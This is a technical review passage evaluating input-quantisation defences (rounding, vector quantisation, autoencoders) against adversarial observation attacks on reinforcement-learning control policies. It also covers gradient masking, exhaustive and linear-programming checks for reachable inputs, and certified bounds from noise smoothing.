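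One of the Hopper results may be an error. Under Action Diff, the rounded policy has a return of 2,620 with a standard deviation of 695 in both settings. Two different attacks are unlikely to match to the last digit by chance, so either the paper repeats one result by mistake or the code produced the same perturbations both times.

On Ant, the white-box search must have followed a nonzero gradient through the rounding step, presumably that of the straight-through estimator. Rounding's true derivative is zero, and a search that used it could have done no more harm than random noise. Random noise left the rounded Ant policy with a score of 5,445, while white-box Action Diff left it with 877. Rounding's remaining protection therefore doesn't come from a zero gradient, although a poor substitute gradient could still have weakened the attack.

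Luu and colleagues also varied the bin width on Hopper. With bins of 0.05, narrower than the attack budget of 0.075, the policy was about as vulnerable to Action Diff and Min Q as plain SAC. Very wide bins sharply reduced the return even without an attack, because the policy received the same input for states that require different actions.

### Vector quantisation, attack by attack

Vector quantisation has the best white-box results, and it is also the defence for which the white-box attacks behave most strangely.

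| Task | Unattacked | Action Diff | Min Q | Robust Sarsa | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,785 | 4,667 → 4,699 | 4,595 → 4,456 | 4,485 → 4,379 | 4,569 → 4,103 |
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,177 → 2,947 | 3,188 → 2,706 | 2,500 → 2,369 | 2,997 → 2,634 |
| Walker2d | 5,455 | 5,400 → 5,560 | 5,333 → 4,823 | 5,225 → 5,370 | 5,211 → 5,193 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 738 → 820 | 814 → 744 | 797 → 621 | 703 → 597 |
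| Reacher | −4.46 | −19.02 → −15.83 | −18.60 → −16.25 | −13.00 → −15.20 | −14.10 → −14.90 |
| Tasks on which knowing $T$ helped | | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Access to $T$ strengthened PA-AD on every task, Min Q and Robust Sarsa on four tasks each, and Action Diff only on Hopper.

This pattern fits the gradient analysis. White-box Action Diff has no gradient to follow inside the starting cell, while Min Q and Robust Sarsa usually have one. PA-AD's adversary can also learn about the quantiser from whole episodes.

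White-box Action Diff did barely more damage than random noise on Ant (4,699 against 4,737) and less on Walker2d (5,560 against 5,298). A search that never left its starting cell would produce results like these. But the gray-box version, which flat cells don't affect, also did almost no damage on these tasks. So even if the white-box search stalled, the codebook seems to have absorbed most of the perturbations from searches that didn't.

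The Reacher results are harder to explain this way. Action Diff weakened there too, with the policy's return rising from −19.02 to −15.83. If the search had stalled everywhere, the return would have been close to −7.57, the policy's return under random noise, so the attack must often have escaped its starting cell. Min Q also weakened, although its gradient doesn't normally vanish. This may be because it tends to push readings back towards the middle of a cell when the policy's error is due to quantisation. An attacker who knows $T$ can always run the gray-box attack instead, so the policy's return under a well-informed Action Diff attacker is at most −19.02.

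Many of these differences are small beside the reported standard deviations. Only six of the 20 are larger than both of the deviations involved:

- PA-AD became stronger on Ant and, by a small margin, on Inverted Pendulum.
- Min Q became stronger on Hopper.
- Robust Sarsa became stronger on Reacher.
- Action Diff and Min Q both became weaker on Reacher.

The deviation of 0.05 for white-box Action Diff on Reacher is suspiciously small, since the deviations for the other seven attacks on that policy range from 0.39 to 2.16.

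The counts need similar caution. If knowing $T$ made no difference, any one attack would still have a 1 in 32 chance of coming out stronger on all five tasks, and the chance of this happening for at least one of four attacks would be about 12 per cent. On the other hand, both settings used the same policies, so some of the reported variation between runs would cancel in a run-by-run comparison. That comparison would show whether the small differences are consistent, but the paper doesn't give the results of individual runs.

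The most damaging attack against Luu and colleagues' codebook defence varied by environment. In the white-box setting, PA-AD produced the lowest return on Ant and Inverted Pendulum, Robust Sarsa on Hopper, and Min Q on Walker2d and Reacher. The fixed order of attack strength that Luu and colleagues assume therefore does not hold for this defence.

### What the codebook costs

The most impressive result is on Ant, where white-box PA-AD reduces plain SAC's return to −962 but the vector-quantised policy keeps 4,103, or 86 per cent of its unattacked return. Without an attack, however, the vector-quantised policy's return is only 4,785, which is 30 per cent below plain SAC's 6,859. Plain SAC also does better under random noise, with 5,637 against 4,737.

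Whether this is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that white-box PA-AD interferes with a fraction $p$ of episodes. The two policies earn the same on average when

$$6859 - 7821\,p = 4785 - 682\,p,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.29$. If attacks are rarer than that, the undefended policy collects more reward. The same calculation puts the threshold at 19 per cent on Walker2d and 12 per cent on Hopper. For a physical machine, of course, one bad fall may matter more than the average.

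Vector quantisation also slows training because it has to keep refitting its codebook. On one Tesla V100 graphics card, a million steps on Ant took 5.3 hours with plain SAC, 5.4 with rounding and 10.5 with vector quantisation. At test time, the codebook lookup made episodes about 20 per cent slower. Luu and colleagues name this extra computation as an obstacle to using the method on images. A denoiser needs only 15 to 20 minutes of extra training once the policy is finished.

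A smaller codebook would take less computation, and on Reacher the policies were consistently robust at every size tested. This is limited evidence about how coarse the cells need to be, because if the entries spread evenly over Reacher's 11 readings, a codebook ten times as large would make the cells only about a fifth narrower.

### Comparison with robustly trained policies

Luu and colleagues also compare their defences with two methods that change the training instead of the input. SAC-SA follows Zhang and colleagues in adding a penalty to the training loss for the largest change in the action distribution that a perturbation in the box can cause. PA-ATLA alternates between training the policy and training a PA-AD adversary. The comparison covers three tasks and uses the white-box results for vector quantisation (VQ).

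| Task | Policy | Unattacked | Action Diff | Min Q | Robust Sarsa | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | VQ | 4,785 | 4,699 | 4,456 | 4,379 | 4,103 |
| | SAC-SA | 6,626 | 4,357 | 3,735 | 3,414 | 1,021 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | – | 4,124 | 2,986 |
| Hopper | VQ | 3,253 | 2,947 | 2,706 | 2,369 | 2,634 |
| | SAC-SA | 3,652 | 3,394 | 2,987 | 2,869 | 2,504 |
| | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,145 | – | 3,002 | 2,521 |
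| Walker2d | VQ | 5,455 | 5,560 | 4,823 | 5,370 | 5,193 |
| | SAC-SA | 5,895 | 5,502 | 5,275 | 5,124 | 4,505 |
| | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,024 | – | 3,966 | 2,248 |

The paper averages all returns, including those with no attack and with random noise, and gets 4,216 for vector quantisation, 4,196 for SAC-SA and 3,824 for PA-ATLA. It concludes that vector quantisation and SAC-SA are comparable. But SAC-SA is better on all three tasks with no attack, and vector quantisation is better on all three under PA-AD, though on Hopper the gap is much smaller than the deviations. Averaging only Action Diff, Robust Sarsa and PA-AD, which all three policies faced, gives 4,139 for vector quantisation, 3,632 for SAC-SA and 3,483 for PA-ATLA.

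SAC-SA's weakness under PA-AD is consistent with *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which describes early robust methods of this kind as not robust enough against stronger attacks. The result also depends on the weight of the penalty, so a differently tuned SAC-SA could score higher or lower than the one in the table. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call this weight one of the most important settings in robust training and note that researchers usually choose it by trying several values. They propose instead raising it during training when the policy isn't robust enough and lowering it when it is.

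Andam and colleagues also correct the bound from Zhang and colleagues that the penalty is based on. The constant should be $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest reward, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 20,000 times that reward instead of about 19,800. More usefully, their version averages the change in the action distribution over the states the policy visits, instead of taking the maximum over all states.

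The figures for PA-ATLA probably come from an earlier paper, because its return under PA-AD on Hopper, 2,521, is exactly what Sun and colleagues reported for their own policy. SA-RL lowered that policy's return more than PA-AD did, so adding SA-RL to the comparison could change the ranking. PA-ATLA builds on PPO, so its low unattacked return on Walker2d may be due more to the training algorithm than to the defence.

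The comparison may favour vector quantisation for another reason. Attacks on the SAC-SA and PA-ATLA policies use exact gradients because those policies have no transformation in front of them, while attacks on the vector-quantised policy rely on substitute gradients. Equal returns under an attack of the same name don't show equal robustness if the attack works less well on one of the policies.

### One small codebook for each reading

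Two months later, in October 2024, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues published the related defence that gives each reading its own learned codebook of 8 or 16 values. For Hopper, it stores at most 176 numbers, compared with 5.5 million for the K-means codebook. It can still represent far more distinct states because the readings can take any combination of values. With eight values for each of 11 readings, there are about 8.6 billion combinations, compared with 500,000 entries in the single codebook.

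Separate codebooks therefore discard less information about the whole state and avoid a computationally intensive search through hundreds of thousands of entries. But they lack the K-means codebook's main obstacle to an attacker, which is that moving the state out of a cell may require shifting many readings together.

Luu, Nguyen and colleagues also trained policies with both their quantiser and SAC-SA, a combination the August paper had left for future work. They report that combining the two increases robustness. The methods are compatible because the quantiser changes only the policy's input, while SAC-SA changes only its training loss.

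It is unclear how much this adds to the white-box evidence. The paper uses ten-step PGD and treats the quantiser as the identity in the backward pass, but it doesn't specify whether the attacks go through the quantiser or target the network alone. If they bypass the quantiser, the tests are gray-box in the sense used here. If they go through it with the straight-through estimator, Action Diff has the same problem with flat cells as before. The paper also doesn't include matched gray-box and white-box attacks, so it can't replicate the August experiment.

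### Later tests of similar preprocessing

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) benchmark seven defences applied after training, including rounding to 4 bits. They tested DQN, PPO and SAC agents on a simulated lunar lander and a motorway driving task, in 192 combinations of attack and defence. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop, much as the autoencoder did on Hopper under random noise. Averaging the last few observations was the most consistently effective defence.

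In the benchmark's software, the attack receives the observation and the policy, and the defence then processes the attack's output. The attacker has no access to the preprocessing $T$, so these tests don't show what happens when an attacker knows it. The agents also hadn't trained on rounded readings, unlike those of Luu and colleagues. The software could support a white-box test if someone combined the defence and the network into a single differentiable policy and passed it to the attack.

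Rounding has also been a poor defence for robots that act on camera images. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses false images generated by a diffusion model to attack two models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. Rounding the images to fewer brightness levels left the attack's success rate at 98 to 100 per cent, compared with 23 and 14 per cent on the same measure for the two models without an attack. The false images aren't limited to small changes in each pixel of the true image, so the result has little bearing on a policy that reads 11 joint measurements, each of which the attacker can shift by up to 0.075.

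## How to tell robustness from a failed attack

The vector-quantised policies of Luu and colleagues kept most of their return even when the attacker knew $T$. Either the attacker could reach few harmful observations, or the attacks failed to find them. We can't tell which from the returns alone, because the robot collects the same reward in both cases.

The second explanation is gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains that a gradient can be useless to an attack because it is tiny, points in the wrong direction or is too noisy. One of its examples is a staircase function, which is what rounding a reading produces. The paper shows that staircase functions also mislead CLEVER, a score that uses a network's gradients to estimate how large a perturbation the network can withstand. Replacing the attack with a gradient-based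 score therefore doesn't solve the problem.

If another method finds a harmful observation that the gradient search missed, that is evidence of gradient masking. A flat transformation alone doesn't prove masking, since an attacker may have a good substitute gradient.

### The precedent in image classification

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were said to withstand white-box attacks but came without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Using BPDA, averaging over randomness and a change of variables, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The six included the input transformations of Guo and colleagues, one of which was rounding. The two defences that didn't mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and their claimed robustness held up.

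The closest case to a quantised policy is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that show which of several thresholds the value exceeds. Its designers knew that ordinary gradient descent wouldn't work on this encoding, so they built an attack specifically for it. Under that attack, a classifier of small colour photographs was still 50 per cent accurate, or 80 per cent when they combined the encoding with adversarial training.

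Their results already showed a sign of trouble. Accuracy was 80 per cent under the white-box attack but 67 per cent under perturbations computed on a different network, so an attack with less information did more damage. Athalye and colleagues then replaced each threshold with a ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to zero for the encoding alone and to 30 per cent for the encoding combined with adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50 per cent, so adding the encoding had made the classifier weaker. This happened because the combined classifier had been trained against an attack that didn't work well.

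Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They then at least partly broke all 13 recent defences they examined, using well-known techniques. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an older defence without adapting it to the new one.

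One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change in the input can change which values are kept, so the output jumps. The published accuracy under attack was 13.1 per cent, or 50.0 per cent with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the jumps, and reduced these figures to 0 and 0.16 per cent.

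The problem still occurs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined another image defence and found that two existing tests would have exposed its gradient masking. One plots the loss over a plane that contains a known harmful input, and the plot was full of spikes where a gradient search would soon get stuck.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have done a comparable audit of input-transformation defences in reinforcement learning. Sun, Liu and colleagues gave their attacker access to every deployed defence, but they were introducing an attack that goes outside the small box. The benchmark by Mohan and colleagues hides the preprocessing from the attacker. The tests below adapt the warning signs from image classification to a policy with a transformation in front of it. They draw mainly on Athalye and colleagues and on the checklist in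 *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can pass every item and still be useless.

### Comparing attacks on the same states

An attacker who knows $T$ can always submit the observation that the gray-box attack found, so the white-box attack should do at least as well. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes a version of this rule among seven checks for masking.

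Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks on each input separately, because averages can hide individual failures. This is harder for a robot, because two attacks will have driven it into different states after a few steps. To compare attacks from the same states, an evaluator can record states from ordinary and attacked episodes and run every search from each one. The evaluator then passes the resulting observations through the deployed $T$ and network and compares the objective values. The white-box search has failed at any state where the gray-box observation scores better.

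The rule is weaker for returns because Action Diff doesn't measure harm. Action Diff's white-box results against vector quantisation are weaker on Reacher and three other tasks. This is a reason to run the test on stored states, but it doesn't show masking by itself.

Athalye and colleagues also advise reporting the best attack for each image instead of the average for each attack. The nearest equivalent available from Luu and colleagues' published results is the lowest average return under any attack, including random noise, in either setting.

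| Task | Plain SAC | Rounding | Vector quantisation | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −962 | 719 | 4,103 | −154 | −150 |
| Hopper | 1,028 | 1,521 | 2,369 | 1,176 | 1,097 |
| Walker2d | 1,782 | 4,019 | 4,823 | 3,011 | 3,143 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 89 | 223 | 597 | 248 | 121 |
| Reacher | −32.3 | −27.4 | −19.0 | −23.1 | −19.5 |

Vector quantisation is still best on every task, though only narrowly on Reacher, where its figure comes from a gray-box attack. The comparison is slightly biased against the defences, because each of their figures is the lowest of nine noisy averages, while plain SAC's is the lowest of five. But all these figures depend on attacks that may have failed.

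### More steps and more starting points

If a search has converged, doubling the number of steps or starting from more random points (restarts) shouldn't make it noticeably stronger. Tramèr and colleagues criticise the original tests of k-Winners-Take-All for using only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. They say restarts can often lower accuracy by a further 10 per cent or more. Luu and colleagues used ten steps and don't mention restarts.

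A quantised policy can pass the first half of this test without being robust. If Action Diff starts in a flat cell and never leaves it, ten thousand steps give the same result as ten. The evaluator should therefore also count how often the search ends in a different cell from the true state. If this happens less often than it does for random draws from the box, the search is stuck.

### Budgets large enough to blind the policy

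A larger box contains every observation in a smaller one, so the best attack never gets weaker as $\varepsilon$ grows. With a large enough $\varepsilon$, the attacker can show the robot the same observation at every step, which leaves the policy with no information about the robot's true state. An evaluator can measure the return for several fixed observations, and an attack with no limit on $\varepsilon$ should do at least as much damage as the worst of them.

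Tramèr and colleagues describe an image defence that failed the equivalent test. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same shade of grey. The attacks in the original evaluation still didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy to zero, so they can't have been working properly.

The attack's step size has to grow with the budget. Ten sign steps of 0.1 can move a reading by at most 1.0, so raising $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 5 without changing the steps would not strengthen the attack, and the policy would look robust. Luu and colleagues varied the budget on Hopper with rounding and on Reacher with vector quantisation, but only for random noise, Action Diff and Min Q.

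### Searches that don't use a slope

Gradient-based attacks should nearly always beat attacks that only try inputs and look at the outputs, because a gradient carries more information. If they don't, something is probably wrong with the gradient. One simple alternative is finite differences, which Pan, Xiao and colleagues use against control policies. The attacker moves one reading up and down by $h$ and divides the change in the objective by $2h$.

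The size of $h$ is critical with a quantiser. For example, the one-dimensional policy rounds to multiples of 0.2 and then triples the result, and the budget is 0.05. At a reading of 0.28, a difference with $h = 0.01$ is zero because both trial readings round to 0.2. With $h = 0.05$, the upper one rounds to 0.4, and the estimated slope of the mean action is $(1.2-0.6)/0.1 = 6$. At the safe reading of 0.20, the estimate is zero for both values of $h$. We can therefore distinguish the vulnerable reading from the safe one using a difference taken across the whole box, but not using the derivative.

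Vector quantisation may require several readings to move together, and changing them one at a time could miss this. The attacker can instead move all of them in random directions $\xi$, drawn from a standard Gaussian, and use the identity

$$\nabla_s\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[L(s+h\xi)\big] = \frac{1}{2h}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\xi\,\big(L(s+h\xi)-L(s-h\xi)\big)\Big].$$

Averaging differences in the objective gives the slope of a smoothed version of it without differentiating $T$. The method that broke k-Winners-Take-All averages gradients instead, which works there because the network's output still has a nonzero slope between its jumps. For a rounded policy, all those gradients would be zero, so the attacker has to use differences.

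Plain random sampling is also worth trying, and Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 draws per input. But random sampling is a weak test when many readings have to change at once. On Hopper with rounding, a uniform draw moves a given reading to the next bin a quarter of the time on average. If the worst input needs all 11 readings to change bins, about one draw in four million finds it, so 10,000 draws would usually miss it.

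### Borrowed perturbations and a defence built to fail

Every white-box evaluation should also include perturbations made without $T$, since they don't depend on a gradient through $T$. Tramèr and colleagues warn that such transfer attacks are usually weak unless the two models are nearly identical, and that even the best typically succeed less than half the time. The gray-box attack has the advantage of using the victim's own weights. An evaluator could add perturbations made on plain SAC or on a policy trained with narrower bins.

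An evaluator can also test the attack on a deliberately broken defence, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. One option is to put rounding with bins of 0.001 in front of the plain Hopper policy. This changes each reading by at most 0.0005, or 1/150 of the attacker's budget, so it should offer practically no protection. Action Diff reduced the undefended policy's return to 1,570 and should do about the same here. If the return stays near the 2,967 that the policy earned under random noise, the attack's code can't handle rounding, and its results with wider bins can't show whether the defence is robust.

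### Trying every rounded input

For some policies that round their inputs, an evaluator can replace all these tests with an exact check, trying every rounded input the attack could produce at each step. On Hopper, each of the 11 readings can reach at most two bins, so there are at most 2,048 inputs to try.

1. For each reading, list the bin values that the attacker can reach.
2. Form every combination of these values.
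3. Run the network on each combination and compute the objective.
4. Keep the best combination, and choose an observation in the box that rounds to it.

Rounding treats each reading separately, so the attacker can reach every combination on the list. The best combination is therefore the exact optimum in that state for the chosen objective, such as the KL divergence or the critic's estimate. Comparing it with PGD's result on the same stored states shows how much PGD misses.

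On Walker2d there are at most 131,072 inputs per state. Repeating the full test of 250 episodes, with up to 1,000 steps each, on all of them would take about 33 billion runs of the network. The network has only two hidden layers of 256 units, so this comes to about $5\times10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, or several minutes at the peak speed of the graphics card that Luu and colleagues used. Real code would be slower, but the check is clearly feasible.

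On Reacher, each reading can fall in up to six bins, which gives up to about 363 million inputs per state, so an evaluator could check only a sample of states. Ant has 111 readings with up to seven values each, and the resulting $10^{94}$ or so combinations are too many to check for even one state.

An evaluator can still bound how far an attack can change the network's output on Ant. The reachable bin values all lie inside a slightly larger box, and convex relaxation, which Robust Sarsa uses to smooth its critic, gives a guaranteed upper bound on the change within that box. The best perturbation found by any search gives a lower bound. A small gap between the bounds shows that the search came close to the largest possible change, but a large gap could be due to either a weak search or a loose relaxation.

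### Finding the codewords within reach

On Ant, vector quantisation is easier to check than rounding. Whatever the attacker does, the network receives one of the 500,000 entries in the codebook, so an evaluator could run the network on all of them. The difficulty is working out which entries the attacker can reach from a given state.

Suppose that the true state $s$ belongs to entry $c_j$, and that a perturbed observation $\tilde s$ belongs to entry $c_k$. With $n$ readings, $\tilde s$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ from $s$, and it is at least as close to $c_k$ as to $c_j$. Applying the triangle inequality twice gives

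$$\|s-c_k\|_2 \le \|s-c_j\|_2 + 2\varepsilon\sqrt n .$$

The attacker can't reach any entry that violates this condition. The quantiser already computes these distances when it looks up the nearest entry, so the filter adds almost no computation. The margin $2\varepsilon\sqrt n$ is about 0.5 on Hopper and 3.2 on Ant. Applying the earlier inequality for leaving a cell, which compares each entry with $c_j$, can then rule out more entries.

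Some of the remaining entries may still be out of reach, because a third entry is closer everywhere in the box. The worst objective value among the survivors is thus a pessimistic bound on what the attacker can do in one step. To make it exact, the evaluator takes the survivors in order, starting with the most harmful, and checks each one. Entry $c_k$ is reachable if some $\tilde s$ in the box satisfies

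$$2\,(c_m-c_k)\cdot\tilde s \le \|c_m\|_2^2-\|c_k\|_2^2$$

for every other surviving entry $c_m$. These conditions are linear in $\tilde s$, so a standard linear-programming solver can find such an observation or prove that none exists. The first entry to pass is the exact optimum.

The policy's high return on Ant would be due to the codebook if few harmful entries turned out to be reachable, and to gradient masking if many were reachable but the white-box searches had missed them.

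### From one step to a whole episode

Even an exact one-step optimum isn't the worst attack over an episode. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that perturbations in reinforcement learning compound along a trajectory, unlike perturbations to images that a classifier labels separately.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attack can also fail with a perfect optimiser if its objective is a poor proxy for success. An exhaustive version of Action Diff finds the largest change in the action distribution, even when a smaller change would do more damage. An exhaustive Min Q can still choose a weak perturbation if its critic is inaccurate. Searching over sequences of perturbations would avoid the proxy but quickly becomes infeasible. On Hopper, there are about 4.2 million combinations for two steps and 8.6 billion for three.

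A trained adversary plans ahead, but its failure does not prove that the policy is robust. The adversary may have had unsuitable settings or too little training, as with nearly all the SA-RL adversaries in the tuning experiment on Walker2d. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence is vulnerable, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

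Exhaustive search could remove one source of failure from PA-AD. On Hopper with rounding, the actor could try all 2,048 inputs instead of following a gradient, and pick the one that brings the victim's action closest to the director's target. The only remaining source of failure would be the director's training. The resulting adversary should, at a minimum, do as much harm as exhaustive versions of Action Diff and Min Q, since it could use either strategy.

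### What a certified bound adds

An attack gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return. A certified lower bound is a proof that no attacker within the budget can push the return below a stated level. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes certified methods from empirical defences, which improve robustness through training but don't guarantee it.

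One way to obtain a guarantee is to smooth the policy by adding fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every reading at every step. Suppose the attacker shifts the observation by $\delta_t$ at step $t$, and let $B$ be an upper limit on $\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}$ for the whole episode. The noise partly hides these shifts. The KL divergence between attacked and unattacked episodes is at most $B^2/2\sigma^2$, because each step contributes $\|\delta_t\|_2^2/2\sigma^2$ and the attack changes nothing else directly. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to $B/2\sigma$. If returns lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, it follows that

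$$\text{average return under attack} \;\ge\; \text{average return without attack} - \frac{B}{2\sigma}\,R_{\max}.$$

This holds for any attacker within the budget, including one that plans ahead and reacts to what the robot does, and for any $T$ applied after the noise. The proof doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it.

The drawback is the amount of noise required. On Inverted Pendulum, with four readings and a budget of 0.3, an attacker who uses the full budget for 1,000 steps has $B = 0.3\sqrt{4{,}000} \approx 19$. The bound guarantees nothing unless $\sigma$ is above 9.5, more than 30 times the budget, and a policy could hardly balance a pole with readings that noisy. If the attacker can act at only one step, $B$ is 0.6, and noise with $\sigma = 1.2$ guarantees that the average falls by at most 250 of the possible 1,000 steps. Even without an attack, that much noise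 might make the cart drop the pole.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues found a similar gap in image classification, where the best uncertified defences often appeared to withstand perturbations orders of magnitude larger than any that could be certified. They also noted that a certificate usually covers only the inputs that were checked. A smoothed policy's guarantee is similarly limited, because an evaluator must estimate the average return without attack from a finite number of episodes. The guarantee therefore holds only with a stated level of confidence and for starting states like those in the test.
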